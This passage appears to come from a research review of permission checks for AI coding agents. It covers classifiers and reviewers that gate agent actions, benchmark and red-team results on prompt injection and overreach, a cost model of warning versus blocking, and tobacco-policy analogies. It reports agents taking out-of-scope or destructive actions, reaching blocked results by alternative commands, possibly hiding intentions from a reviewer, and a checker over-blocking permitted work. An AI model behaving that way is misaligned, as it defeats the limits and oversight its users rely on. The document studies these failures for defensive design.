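| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 |

The gate helped all four models, while advice made two of them slightly worse. When the agents consulted the advice, they usually changed their action, but the change seldom made the action safer.

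The gate used about six times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as running the agent without predictions, and GLM's task completion fell from 86% to 77%. It also worked less reliably on simulated household tasks, where it raised Gemini's rate of confirmed safe success from 20% to 33% but lowered GLM's from 28% to 21%. Safety sometimes still improved when the researchers corrupted the predictions, so some of the benefit may come from making the agent think again rather than from the prediction's content.

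Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, found a larger gap when the warning came after the action. They set 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Under YoloFS, the agent got a summary of the changed files after each command and could undo the changes. It did so in 66 tasks, but 35% of the 102 still ended in harm. Their own system, Caper, gave similar information to a separate model that could reject the command, and 8% ended in harm. In normal use, YoloFS ends with a review by the user, who might catch some of what the agent missed.

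### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI also uses a separate model whose only job is to decide whether an action should run. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the main agent is rewarded in training for finishing the task, which creates pressure to treat an approval as one more obstacle.

Codex relies on its sandbox more than auto mode does. The agent works freely inside the sandbox, and Auto-review checks only requests to go outside it. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Manual approval would have interrupted the user for each of the other 720. Auto-review approved 713 of them and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

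The reviewer also gets more information than Anthropic's classifier, because it receives tool outputs and can run read-only checks. OpenAI stops the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews. On synthetic tests, the reviewer caught 90.3% of overreach and 99.3% of prompt injections aimed at running hostile code or stealing data. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers still misled it, and that a model hiding its intentions could do harm inside the sandbox, which the reviewer does not monitor.

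### Evidence from real use

Anthropic compared flagged sessions from May and June 2026, before auto mode became the default, and found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic had a model grade each session for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm meant a severity score of at least 7 out of 10, the level of deleting rows from a company's live database. The rate was lower in auto mode at every level of severity Anthropic tested.

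The comparison was not randomised, and some users choose manual approval for dangerous work. One Gusto engineer interviewed by Vorwerck turns off auto mode when working on production systems and checks each call by hand. If many people do this, serious harm would be more common in the manual sessions even if auto mode prevented none.

The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not report how often its systems flagged sessions in each mode. If they flagged auto mode sessions three times as often, auto mode would have the higher rate of serious harm per session. The study of 1,053 testers avoids both problems because the testers and the classifier judged the same commands, but the work was artificial.

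Anthropic also had outside companies attack auto mode. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for safety, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of these attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

Another company, Trajectory Labs, tried 72 prompt injections ten times each. None succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded when the same models ran without permission checks, so the models' own resistance explains nearly all of this result. Auto-review made a bigger difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, cutting the success rate from 19% to 5.8%. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

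### Independent tests and unstated limits

Academic researchers found much higher error rates when requests left the agent's limits unclear. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks in running software systems, with deliberately vague targets or risks. Auto mode let through 81% of the overreaching actions, some of which were of a kind it does not send to the classifier. Of the 160 actions the classifier did judge, it missed 70% of the overreaching ones and blocked 32% of the legitimate ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to their much harder tasks.

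In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same 128 tasks, including branch clean-ups, on newer versions of three products. Claude Code's checker approved 54% of the out-of-scope actions, Codex's 93% and Qwen Code's 80%. None of the checkers was significantly more likely to block a forbidden action than a permitted one.

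The researchers then looked at why. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke limits that appeared in neither the user's request nor any tool output. For example, one user asked the agent to delete old files. The benchmark's answer key allowed deleting only the user's own files, but the request did not mention ownership. A person reading the same request could not have known about that limit either. So Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating the limits and had the checkers judge the same actions again.

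| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved, before → after | Permitted actions blocked, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

Stating the limits reduced both kinds of error, which the second stage of auto mode's classifier cannot do. It helped the agents even more than the checkers. When the agents repeated the tasks with the added sentence, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs, so the checkers had no overreach to catch. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) reports a similar effect on synthetic cases, where spelling out what each rule covers and excludes raised detection and usually reduced false alarms.

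Real users would gain less, because Yang and colleagues took their sentences from the answer key. A user who could list every limit in advance would already have given a better instruction. Some errors also remained. Claude Code blocked a few permitted deletions of remote branches. In one run, Codex's reviewer approved 16 of the 30 actions it rated as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, mostly because they looked small or reversible.

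Using a stronger model as the checker did not solve the problem. Claude Opus 5.5 reduced Claude Code's misses from 10 of 24 to 1 of 24, but only because it refused to answer at the second stage, which Claude Code treats as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

### Fixed rules and observed effects

A deterministic rule gives the same answer every time and does not require guessing what the user meant. Sankar and colleagues wrote such rules for simulated customer service in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and proved that their program applies the rules correctly. One rule blocks an exchange until the customer has confirmed it. Agents carried out at least 33 forbidden calls without the rules and none with them.

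That guarantee applies only to what the rules cover. A model acting as judge still found breaches of the wider written policy in 6.5% of conversations, compared with 9.7% without the rules. Strict rules can also stop useful work. In a second test, Sankar and colleagues let agents read data but change almost nothing. Direct attacks then succeeded 6% of the time, down from 58%, but agents completed 13% of harmless tasks, down from 53%.

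Many security instructions don't fit a fixed rule. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) estimates that built-in permission rules could express 16.6% of the security instructions developers write in Claude Code's notes files, though its human checks suggest the true figure is lower. "Never commit secrets", for example, depends on what a file contains, which permission rules do not inspect. Companies therefore combine the two methods. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, use fixed rules to forbid the most dangerous commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents, and leave the rest to the classifier.

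An agent may also get a blocked result by using a different command, so a block has to cover outcomes as well as named commands. Caper tries to do this by running a command before deciding whether to allow it. It takes a snapshot of the agent's sandbox, runs the command there with the network off, and records which files the command changed, which secrets it read and where it tried to connect. A model compares these effects with the user's request. If the model rejects them, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

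Wu and colleagues tested Caper inside Claude Code in place of the built-in classifier. The share of tasks that ended in harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0% on 682 tasks, and from 63% to 7% on the 102 tasks with hidden damage. Both methods used the same OpenAI model as judge, so these figures do not measure auto mode with Anthropic's own classifier model. When the judge had a model's prediction of what a command would do instead of the observed effects, about as little harm got through, but it blocked 62% of harmless commands instead of 1%.

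Like YoloFS, Caper can undo only local changes. It could report an agent's attempt to reach a shared server, but it could not let the agent delete branches there and then restore them.

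## How do the costs of warning and blocking compare?

If nobody can undo an action, a safeguard has to deal with it before it runs. Letting the action run risks harm, a warning takes someone's time and may not stop the harm, and a block stops useful work as well as damage. A small expected-cost model puts these on one scale. An expected cost is an average over many similar actions, so a 2% chance of losing $1,000 counts as $20.

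### The cost of one flagged action

Suppose a safeguard flags an action and can then allow it, warn someone or block it. The model needs six quantities.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the flagged action is harmful | 0.02 |
| L | Loss if a harmful action runs | Varies |
| B | Value of a harmless action, lost if it does not run | $20 |
| c | Cost of the attention that a warning takes | $0.50 |
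| h | Share of harmful actions that a warned person stops | 0.136 or 0.9 |
| f | Share of harmless actions that a warned person wrongly refuses | 0.03 |

Suppose an action is harmful with probability p, a harmful action does damage L, and a harmless one is worth B. Allowing the action has an expected loss of pL. Blocking it has an expected loss of (1 − p)B, the value of the harmless work that doesn't get done. With a warning, a person spends attention worth c on the decision, and refuses a harmful action with probability h and a harmless one with probability f. The expected loss is then c + p(1 − h)L + (1 − p)fB, the sum of the attention, the damage from harmful actions the person approves, and the value of harmless ones the person refuses.

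The values of p, B, c and f are invented. The lower value of h is the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused, and the higher value represents a hypothetical, very good reviewer. The table shows the expected cost of each choice for four sizes of loss.

| L | Allow | Warn (h = 0.136) | Warn (h = 0.9) | Block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $2.00 | $2.82 | $1.29 | $19.60 |
| $700 | $14.00 | $13.18 | $2.49 | $19.60 |
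| $5,000 | $100.00 | $87.49 | $11.09 | $19.60 |
| $20,000 | $400.00 | $346.69 | $41.09 | $19.60 |

A warning is cheaper than allowing the action when L is greater than [c + (1 − p)fB] / ph, and cheaper than blocking it when L is less than [(1 − p)(1 − f)B − c] / p(1 − h). With h = 0.136, a warning is the best choice only for losses between about $400 and $1,071. With h = 0.9, the range is about $60 to $9,256. Yan measured an h of about 0.6 when people approved every action, which would give a range of about $91 to $2,290.

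Poor detection narrows the range of losses for which a warning is the cheapest option, at both ends. When the possible loss is small, the warning prevents too little harm to cover the cost of the interruption. When the loss is large, the reviewer misses too many harmful actions, and blocking is cheaper. Even within the range, a warning saves little if the reviewer is poor. At L = $980, where allowing and blocking both cost $19.60, a warning costs $18.02 with the poor reviewer and $3.05 with the good one.

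A warning can be the best choice at some value of L only if the reviewer's h − f is greater than c / ((1 − p)B). In the example, h must exceed about 0.056. Anthropic's testers refused only about 5% of dangerous commands after 50 or more prompts, so by then a warning would not be the best choice at any value of L. The condition depends on h − f because someone who refuses harmful and harmless actions equally often adds no information about which actions are harmful, however often they refuse.

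Pauker and Kassirer (1980) propose a similar model for medicine in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*. They advise doctors to withhold treatment when a disease is unlikely enough, to treat without further testing when it is likely enough, and to test only in between. A less accurate or riskier test is worth doing in fewer cases, just as a warning is worth giving in fewer cases when people often ignore it.

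The attention cost c includes the agent's waiting time as well as the reviewer's reading time. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models a question to a person as a fee for the answer plus a charge for each period the agent waits. If waiting raised c from $0.50 to $5, a warning in the example would not be worth giving for any value of L unless the reviewer stopped at least 29% of harmful actions.

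### Why most flags are wrong when harm is rare

The chance p that a flagged action is harmful depends on how accurate the check is and how common harmful actions are. Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, and a check catches 83% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.4% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 actions, it flags 83 of the 100 harmful ones and about 400 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so only about 17% of its flags are correct.

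These are the published rates for Claude Code's classifier in March 2026. The 17% is only an illustration, because the rates come from different datasets and the 1 in 1,000 is an assumption. If 1 action in 10,000 were harmful, about 2% of the classifier's flags would be correct. The worked example uses this 2% as the value of p.

Other alarms have the same problem. According to *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, even a sensitive detector with a low false-alarm rate will mostly go off when no crash is coming, because crashes are so rare. Herley (2009) argued in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* that browser users were right to ignore certificate warnings because, as far as Herley could determine, every one they saw was a false positive. If so, some of the people who clicked through SSL warnings had learned from experience that the warnings were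 false.

A check can justify a block even if most of its flags are wrong. Before a flag, the chance of harm is 1 in 1,000, so blocking is cheaper than allowing only if the loss would exceed about $20,000. A flag raises the chance to 17%, which lowers that threshold to about $96. At 17%, the check blocks about five harmless actions for each harmful one, and five needless $20 blocks cost less than one $5,000 accident. The same flags are harder to use as warnings, because a person who finds that most of them are wrong may start to approve everything.

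### Telling harmful from harmless

In signal detection theory, which psychologists and engineers use to study how well people and machines notice things, h is the hit rate and f is the false alarm rate. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000) explain in *Fuzzy signal detection theory* that the theory measures accuracy separately from bias and applies to people, machines or both together. Here, accuracy is how well a person or machine tells harmful actions from harmless ones, and bias is how readily it refuses when unsure.

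The usual measure of accuracy is d′ = z(h) − z(f), where h is the hit rate, f is the false-alarm rate, and z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A reviewer who cannot tell the two kinds of action apart has a d′ of zero. With h = 0.136 and f = 0.03, d′ is about 0.8, and with h = 0.9 and the same f, it is about 3.2.

A reviewer can raise h by refusing more often, without becoming more accurate. Someone with a d′ of 0.8 who refused 30% of harmless actions would stop about 60% of harmful ones. In the example, a warning to this person would be the best choice for losses between about $530 and $1,660. The right amount of caution therefore depends on the size of the possible loss, with the lenient reviewer more useful at $450 and the cautious one at $1,500.

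This exposes a flaw in holding h and f fixed. In *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, Mungan criticises the medical version of the model for treating a test's accuracy rates as constants, when a doctor can choose a different cut-off for each patient. Fixing the rates makes testing look worthwhile less often than it is. The same criticism applies to warnings if people become more careful as the stakes rise, as many developers say they do.

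Anthropic did not report how many harmless commands its testers refused, so the testers' 13.6% could reflect low accuracy, a bias towards saying yes, or both. Hossain and colleagues measured both rates, which give a d′ of about 1.3 for their conventional prompt and about 1.8 for their plain summary of what the agent had done. The summary therefore helped people tell harmful requests from harmless ones, rather than only making them more cautious. Even if the summary doubled c to $1, it would widen the range in which warnings are useful in the example from about $230–$1,590 to about $250–$3,300.

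### An alarm and a person together

In many agents, an automatic check decides which prompts a person sees. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed this arrangement in factories, cockpits and power plants. Designers usually tune an alarm for the best balance of misses and false alarms when it works alone. Sorkin and Woods showed mathematically that this setting is not the best once a person has to respond, because performance then depends heavily on how that person divides their attention. Designers should therefore account for the operator's workload when they set the alarm.

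A classifier tuned to block an agent's actions may need a different threshold if it is used to trigger questions to a person instead. The agent can often recover from an unnecessary block with one retry, but an unnecessary question takes up the person's attention and may make them less likely to read the next one.

Some experimental evidence favours more alarms rather than fewer. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, had student pilots keep a cursor on a target while also watching for aircraft on a collision course. The alert was right about 75% of the time. In one experiment it made as many misses as false alarms, and in the other it made four false alarms for every miss. The pilots complied less with the second alert, but their accuracy improved and they did better at the main task, probably because they could trust the alert's silence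 and stop checking the traffic themselves.

However, more than half of the aircraft in these experiments were on a collision course, so even the alert with more false alarms was right 72% of the times it sounded. An agent's classifier might be right in 17% of its warnings, or 2%. The pilots' results support tolerating some false alarms, but they don't show how people behave when nearly every alarm is false.

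A person also adds less as the automatic check improves. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, asked students to find weapons in images of luggage with help from an automatic detector. When the detector gave a simple danger-or-safe alarm and was right 70% of the time, the students and detector together scored about 70% higher than the detector alone on d′, a measure of how well they told dangerous bags from safe ones. When it was right 90% of the time, they scored only 11% higher. When the 90% detector also gave graded levels of confidence, the students did worse than it would have alone. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only six students at each level of reliability, but the pattern is consistent with Anthropic's study, in which testers added almost nothing to the classifier.

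### The cost of one more warning

The basic model counts the burden of each warning separately, but all warnings draw on the same attention. *The security cost of cheap user interaction* (2011) describes every unnecessary prompt as harming all the others, much as a factory's pollution harms its neighbours, and considers a tax on using up people's attention. Robinson, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2019), in *Efficient Warnings, Not "Wolf or Puppy" Warnings*, give the example of a mother who warns her child about a hundred things. Telling the child never to play in puddles may do net harm if it makes the child slightly less likely to look both ways before crossing the street.

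Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate of this hidden cost. Testers' refusals fell from about 17% to 5% over 50 prompts, or about 0.24 percentage points per prompt. If 50 more flagged actions are still to come, each with a 2% chance of causing a $1,000 loss, one extra prompt now would add about $2.40 in expected harm later, nearly five times its direct cost of $0.50. This estimate assumes that the prompts caused the decline and that the decline was steady, but the study doesn't establish either.

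In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a stream of decisions. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a set number of reviews, then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further review until reliability reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews, sending all 125 test actions to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while sending only the riskiest 64% of actions let 42% through. Reviewing more actions made the simulated system less safe, but this follows directly from the fatigue Turan assumed, which was not measured in real reviewers.

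Field data suggest that attention falls, though the cause is less clear. *Habituation at the Gate*, a 2026 study of people reviewing code written by agents, found that reviewers approved more over time while leaving 28% fewer comments. They may have stopped looking closely or had good reason to trust the agent more.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) compared several policies for when to prompt the user and found that fewer prompts helped only if the remaining ones covered the actions that mattered, so cutting prompts at random would not help much. The ranking of the policies also changed with the assumed rate of fatigue.

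### What happens after a block

The basic model also assumes that blocking a harmless action destroys its whole value, but Anthropic found that a blocked agent usually only has to try again. If the agent finds an equally good alternative nine times out of ten, B falls from $20 to $2 on average. Blocking is then cheaper than allowing once the loss from a harmful action exceeds $98, rather than $980, and a warning is worth giving only if the reviewer stops more than about 29% of harmful actions. Anthropic's testers would fall well short of that rate, even at the start of a session.

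An agent doesn't resent being blocked and can try another route in seconds, which may be the most important difference between blocking an agent and blocking a person. That speed doesn't help when a task, such as deleting a particular set of branches on a server, can be done only one way.

However, some blocked users may run the same command themselves. If a quarter of them do, the expected cost of a block becomes three-quarters of the ordinary cost of blocking plus a quarter of the cost of allowing the action. For a $5,000 loss, it rises from $19.60 to $39.70. Workarounds add cost only when the potential loss is large enough that blocking is cheaper than allowing the action.

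Users can also switch off the whole safeguard, which removes its protection from every later action. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission prompts turned off. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 reports of file damage and related flaws, of which 80 involved automatic approval. These users were avoiding prompts rather than blocks, so a comparison should count this loss of protection against warnings too.

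### Losses that an average hides

A 50% chance of losing $20 and a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing $1 million both have an expected cost of $10. Most small companies wouldn't treat them as equal, because they could absorb the first loss but might not survive the second. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), which is about agents that rely on stored information, addresses this by letting the agent act only if the expected loss is low enough and the probability of a loss above a set size is also below a limit. A limit of one in a million would stop the second gamble even if its expected loss were acceptable.

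Mistakes can also build on one another. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models how an unreviewed error spreads through later unreviewed actions. In its example, the expected harm from one unreviewed action is a third of the cost of reviewing it. Reviewing nothing would minimize the total cost if errors stayed separate, but because they spread, the total is lowest when about a fifth of the actions are reviewed. The numbers are illustrative, but they show why a long unattended run may need a check even when the expected harm from each step alone wouldn't justify one.

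Other people may bear the loss as well. Suppose an action is worth $19.60 to the user and has a 2% chance of causing $2,000 of damage, of which $200 falls on the user and the rest on colleagues. The user's own expected loss is only $4, so a careful but selfish user approves the action. The total expected loss is $40, so blocking the action would have been better for the group as a whole. A clearer warning would not change the user's decision, because the user already understands the risk. Even if users have a right to take their own risks, that right would not cover the colleagues' share.

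### When to inform and when to prohibit

Economists have asked the same question about dangerous products. Robinson and colleagues sort consumers by whether using a product would leave them better or worse off, and by whether a warning makes them stop. A warning benefits only people who stop using a product that would have left them worse off. It harms people who give up a product that would have left them better off, and it may cause anxiety in people who keep using the product. These groups correspond closely to h, f and c.

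The harm to people whom a warning wrongly deters can outweigh its benefit to everyone else. In 2001, the US Food and Drug Administration advised pregnant women and others of childbearing age to avoid fish that are high in mercury. Robinson and colleagues cite a study by Shimshack and Ward, who found that the households at risk ate less fish of all kinds and so lost its nutritional benefits. Shimshack and Ward estimated the resulting health loss at about $30 per household, compared with a gain of about $587 if the households had switched to low-mercury fish.

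The main argument for warning people about a risky product rather than banning it is that people differ. Some value the product highly or face little danger from it, and a ban stops them from using it too. A ban makes more sense when almost nobody should use the product, or when people cannot use the information in a warning. By this reasoning, a warning is appropriate when an agent is about to delete branches from a server, because some users want the branches deleted and know that nobody needs them. A block is better when the agent is about to send a company's passwords to a stranger, because hardly any user would want that.

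Unlike a block, a warning lets the user apply information that a classifier may lack, such as that a project ended last week or that a colleague has already saved a copy. This works only if the warning shows the user enough to connect what they know with what the agent is about to do.

Evidence from consumers suggests that people can use hazard information. Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1986), in *Informational Regulation of Consumer Health Risks*, surveyed almost 400 people and found that the precautions they took matched the level of risk on the label and the economic benefit of being careful. They concluded that hazard information could be an alternative to more direct regulation. But answering a survey about a hazardous product is very different from approving an agent's fiftieth command in an afternoon, so the result is much stronger evidence for rare, informative warnings than for routine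 prompts.

People can also investigate a risk themselves, which takes effort. Wickelgren (2023) argues that regulators should consider how a rule changes people's incentive to do so. A ban on the most harmful products can save everyone the trouble of checking for them. Similarly, a hard block on a few disastrous commands could let users review other commands without watching for those few. But it could also make users careless if they assume that any command they can approve is safe.

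### When nobody knows the numbers

The most serious objection to this comparison is that nobody knows p or L for a new kind of action. Herley complained in 2009 that data on the frequency and severity of attacks were scarce, and agents gain new tools faster than anyone can collect accident statistics. Even judgements about familiar actions vary. Turan had an AI model label the 125 test actions while playing three different reviewers. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of them safe, and the cautious one only 45. Real reviewers could plausibly disagree in the same way, though these were simulated.

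A rough estimate is often enough to choose between allowing and blocking an action. With p = 0.02, blocking is the better choice when the possible loss is more than 49 times the value of the action. The possible loss is clearly below that threshold for a scratch file and clearly above it for a company's customer database. Anthropic's scale for grading harm takes roughly this approach. It runs from 0, for a reversible change such as overwriting a scratch file, to 10, for irreversible damage to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code.

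Errors in p also matter less near the dividing line. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) proves that expected cost rises the more an AI overestimates or underestimates its own accuracy. Acting and asking have the same expected cost at the line, so a small misjudgement there adds little to that cost, though a large one can add a lot.

The worked example suggests that a warning is a sensible response to uncertainty only when the person is a good detector. With h = 0.136, the largest L for which a warning is best is only 2.7 times the smallest, so someone who knows L only to within a factor of ten cannot be confident that a warning is right. With h = 0.9, the largest is about 150 times the smallest.

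Designers can also avoid assigning a value to p. *SAFETY SENTRY* has an adjustable threshold that makes it ask more or less often without changing which actions it refuses. An organisation can choose a setting that asks about at most 5% of the actions that should simply run, or one that silently runs at most 5% of the actions it should ask about. Choosing between them still implies a view of how bad each error is. Turan's own scoring counted a missed disaster as 50 times worse than a needless question, and the policy that scored best under that ratio was to ask about almost everything.

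The objection is strongest for very unlikely disasters. If an action worth $20 might cause a $1 million loss, blocking is cheaper whenever the chance of harm is above about 1 in 50,000. Nobody can establish such a small probability from a few hundred uses of a new tool, and if the action is blocked, nobody finds out whether it would have been harmful. Where possible, a team can run the action on a copy of the data first, which limits the loss (L) while the team learns about the chance of harm (p). Where no copy is possible, the formula gives no reliable answer, and the team has to decide how large a loss it is prepared to risk.

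## What have warnings and bans done to smoking?

In 1966 the United States became the first country to require health warnings on cigarette packs. By 2021 more than 120 countries required the warnings to include pictures of the harm. Some governments have also banned a cigarette flavour, smoking in certain places or, for a few months, all cigarette sales. Researchers have followed smokers through each of these measures.

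### Pictures on the pack

The US Congress ordered picture warnings in 2009, but tobacco companies sued. In 2012 a federal appeals court wrote that the regulator had "not provided a shred of evidence" that such pictures reduce smoking. Few experiments had measured smoking itself by then. *Pictorial cigarette pack warnings* (Noar, Hall and colleagues, 2015) combined 37 experiments and found that picture warnings did better than text warnings on 12 of 17 outcomes. These included attention, emotional reaction and the intention to quit, but people who intend to quit often fail to do so.

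Brewer, Hall and colleagues (2016) ran a larger trial to fill this gap, reported in *Effect of Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings on Changes in Smoking Behavior*. For four weeks, 2,149 smokers in California and North Carolina brought their cigarettes to weekly appointments. For half of them, staff stuck a picture and a written warning over the top half of the front and back of each pack. For the others, staff put one of the existing text warnings on the side.

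Among smokers given picture warnings, 40% tried to quit for at least a day, compared with 34% of those given text warnings. By the end, 5.7% of the picture group and 3.8% of the text group had gone a week without smoking. The pictures therefore led about six more smokers in every hundred to try to quit, and about two more to stop for a week, though the increase in stopping for a week could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly four in every hundred.

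The picture warnings did not make smokers think they were more likely to be harmed, but they did cause more fear, disgust and conversations about the warning. Chrome's redesigned SSL warning also changed what people did without teaching them much about the danger. However, the picture warnings were bigger and more prominent than the text ones, so size and position may explain part of their effect.

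A second trial was less encouraging. In *Effect of Graphic Warning Labels on Cigarette Packs on US Smokers' Cognitions* (2021), Strong, Pierce and colleagues recruited 357 daily smokers in San Diego who were not ready to quit. Participants bought their usual brand through the study's website. For three months it came in its normal pack, a blank pack, or an Australian-style pack with a picture such as a gangrenous foot.

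Smokers shown the pictures thought about quitting more often and enjoyed their cigarettes less, but they did not smoke less than the others. All three groups cut down by about two cigarettes a day, and between 3.5% and 5.5% of each group had stopped for 30 days. Saliva tests for cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine, also showed no difference between the groups.

The two trials conflict less than they seem to. About a quarter of Brewer's participants had already tried to quit in the month before the trial, while Strong and colleagues excluded anyone who was ready to quit. Brewer and colleagues counted a single day without cigarettes as an attempt and relied on what smokers told them. Their four-week trial was also too short to show how many quitters started smoking again.

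Strong's trial was also too small to rule out a benefit. With fewer than 120 people in each group, the odds of quitting with pictures on the pack could have been anywhere from a third to nearly four times the odds with a normal pack. Brewer's estimate of about 1.5 times is well within that range. Strong's participants also got roughly half their cigarettes elsewhere, in ordinary packs. The most likely explanation is that pictures help some people who already want to quit and do little for those who don't.

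Some smokers responded to picture warnings by hiding their packs. *Effect of Graphic Warning Labels on Cigarette Pack–Hiding Behavior Among Smokers* (Pierce, Kealey and colleagues, 2022) reports on the same San Diego trial, which asked participants by text message whether they had hidden their pack from others. With the picture packs, the share who did so at least some of the time rose from 41% to 57%, but it was back to its original level a month after those packs stopped. With normal packs, the share barely changed.

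Graphic warnings may have been useful even though smokers responded by hiding their packs. In UC San Diego's *Graphic Warnings on Cigarette Labels Led Smokers to Hide Packs*, Pierce suggested that teenagers who see fewer packs may come to think of smoking as less acceptable. If so, a warning can affect bystanders even if it doesn't help the person who receives it, though the trial did not test this.

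### Banning a flavour

Menthol makes cigarette smoke less harsh, and menthol cigarettes are especially popular with young people. Governments that banned them hoped fewer people would start smoking and more would quit.

Canada's provinces began to ban menthol cigarettes in 2015, and a national ban on menthol as an additive followed in October 2017. *Analysis of Wholesale Cigarette Sales in Canada After Menthol Cigarette Bans* (Chaiton, Schwartz and colleagues, 2021) found that legal menthol sales fell to zero in every province. Total cigarette sales fell by 4.6% (95% interval 1.0% to 8.2%), though the data left out some contraband.

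Britain and the European Union banned cigarettes with a "characterising flavour", meaning one that changes the product's smell and taste. The British ban took effect in May 2020. Yet Buss, Tattan-Birch and colleagues (2024) found in *Smoking prevalence and purchasing of menthol cigarettes since the menthol flavour ban* that 16.2% of British smokers still described their usual cigarettes as menthol in late 2020. In early 2023 the figure was 13.7%, or roughly a million people.

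Smuggling does not seem to explain this. About 94% of the menthol smokers had bought tobacco from ordinary legal sources, and they used illegal sources only slightly more often than other smokers. The ban did not cover menthol filters, capsules to push into a filter, or scented cards to slip into a pack, and companies appear to have launched some of these in response. Manufacturers also sold cigarettes that smokers might perceive as menthol, and argued that the flavour was not strong enough to be "characterising".

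The ban may still have worked on teenagers, the people it was mainly meant for. An earlier English study found that the menthol share among smokers aged 16 to 19 fell from 12.1% in February 2020 to 3.0% that August. Between 2020 and 2023, menthol smoking fell by almost two-thirds in Wales but hardly changed in England. The ban was worded the same way in both countries, so the wording cannot fully explain the result in England.

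*Tobacco use behaviors in response to menthol restriction* (Wright, Tewolde and colleagues, 2025) covers studies in which menthol smokers reported what they did after a ban.

| Place | Quit smoking | Switched to non-menthol cigarettes | Still smoked menthol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 21.5% | 59.1% | 19.5% |
| Netherlands | 26.1% | 40.0% | 33.0% |
| Massachusetts (smokers who did not vape) | 3.6% | – | 95.3% |

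More people kept smoking menthol in the Netherlands, where the ban used the looser European wording, than in Canada. Dutch smokers also quit slightly more often, but the studies used different samples and follow-up periods, so that difference may mean little. Some smokers would have quit without a ban. In Canada, 21.5% of menthol smokers quit, but so did 14.0% of people who smoked other cigarettes over the same period, so the ban's contribution was probably closer to 7 or 8 percentage points.

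The Massachusetts ban had a different gap, because menthol cigarettes remained legal in most other states. Nearly all the smokers in the study found another source, although 29.6% had said before the ban that they would quit. Canadian smokers also misjudged what they would do. Only 5.8% expected to move to other flavoured products, such as e-cigarettes, but 29.1% were using them a month after the ban.

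### Twenty weeks without legal cigarettes

South Africa banned all tobacco sales from 27 March to 17 August 2020 as part of its response to COVID-19. The government feared that smokers would become more seriously ill and fill the hospitals.

*When Cigarette Sales Suddenly Become Illegal* (van der Zee, Filby and van Walbeek, 2022) surveyed smokers online during the ban. About 9% said they had quit. Of those who kept smoking, 93% had bought cigarettes during the lockdown, even though the average price rose by more than 240% between March and June. But they smoked an average of 18% fewer cigarettes a day.

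The researchers had advertised the survey to people who had signed a petition against the ban, so the sample probably included too many determined smokers. But a more representative survey found even less quitting. *Quitting behavior during the tobacco sales ban in South Africa* (Van Walbeek, Hill and Filby, 2023) used a national telephone survey from late 2020 that included 737 people who had smoked before the ban. Of these, 7.8% quit during the ban, but more than half of the quitters had started again by the time of the interview, leaving only 3.5% who stayed off cigarettes after the ban. Another 3.7% smoked throughout the ban and quit after it ended.

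Several conditions weakened this ban. Untaxed cigarettes already made up about 30% of the market in 2017, so smokers knew where to find them. The government offered no help with quitting. Smokers also knew the ban was temporary, which gave them a reason to put up with high prices for a few months. A permanent ban in a country with little smuggling might do better, but South Africa's experience doesn't show whether it would.

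The ban also changed who sold the cigarettes. In the online sample, the multinational companies' market share fell from 77% before the ban to less than 23% by June. Most of the rest then belonged to smaller producers, whose prices were often too low to include the full tax. By September the multinationals had recovered only to 64%. Van der Zee and colleagues argue that a large tax rise would have done as much for health while raising revenue, but they did not test this.

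### Australia's black market

Australia taxes cigarettes at about A$1.50 each but has never banned them, and since July 2024 it has allowed only pharmacies to sell vapes. Official bodies agree that illegal sales have grown enormously but disagree about how large they are.

| Official body | What it measured | Illegal share |
|---|---|---|
| Tax office | Tobacco, 2023–24 | about 25% |
| Illicit Tobacco and E-cigarette (ITEC) Commissioner | Tobacco, 2024–25 | 50–60% |
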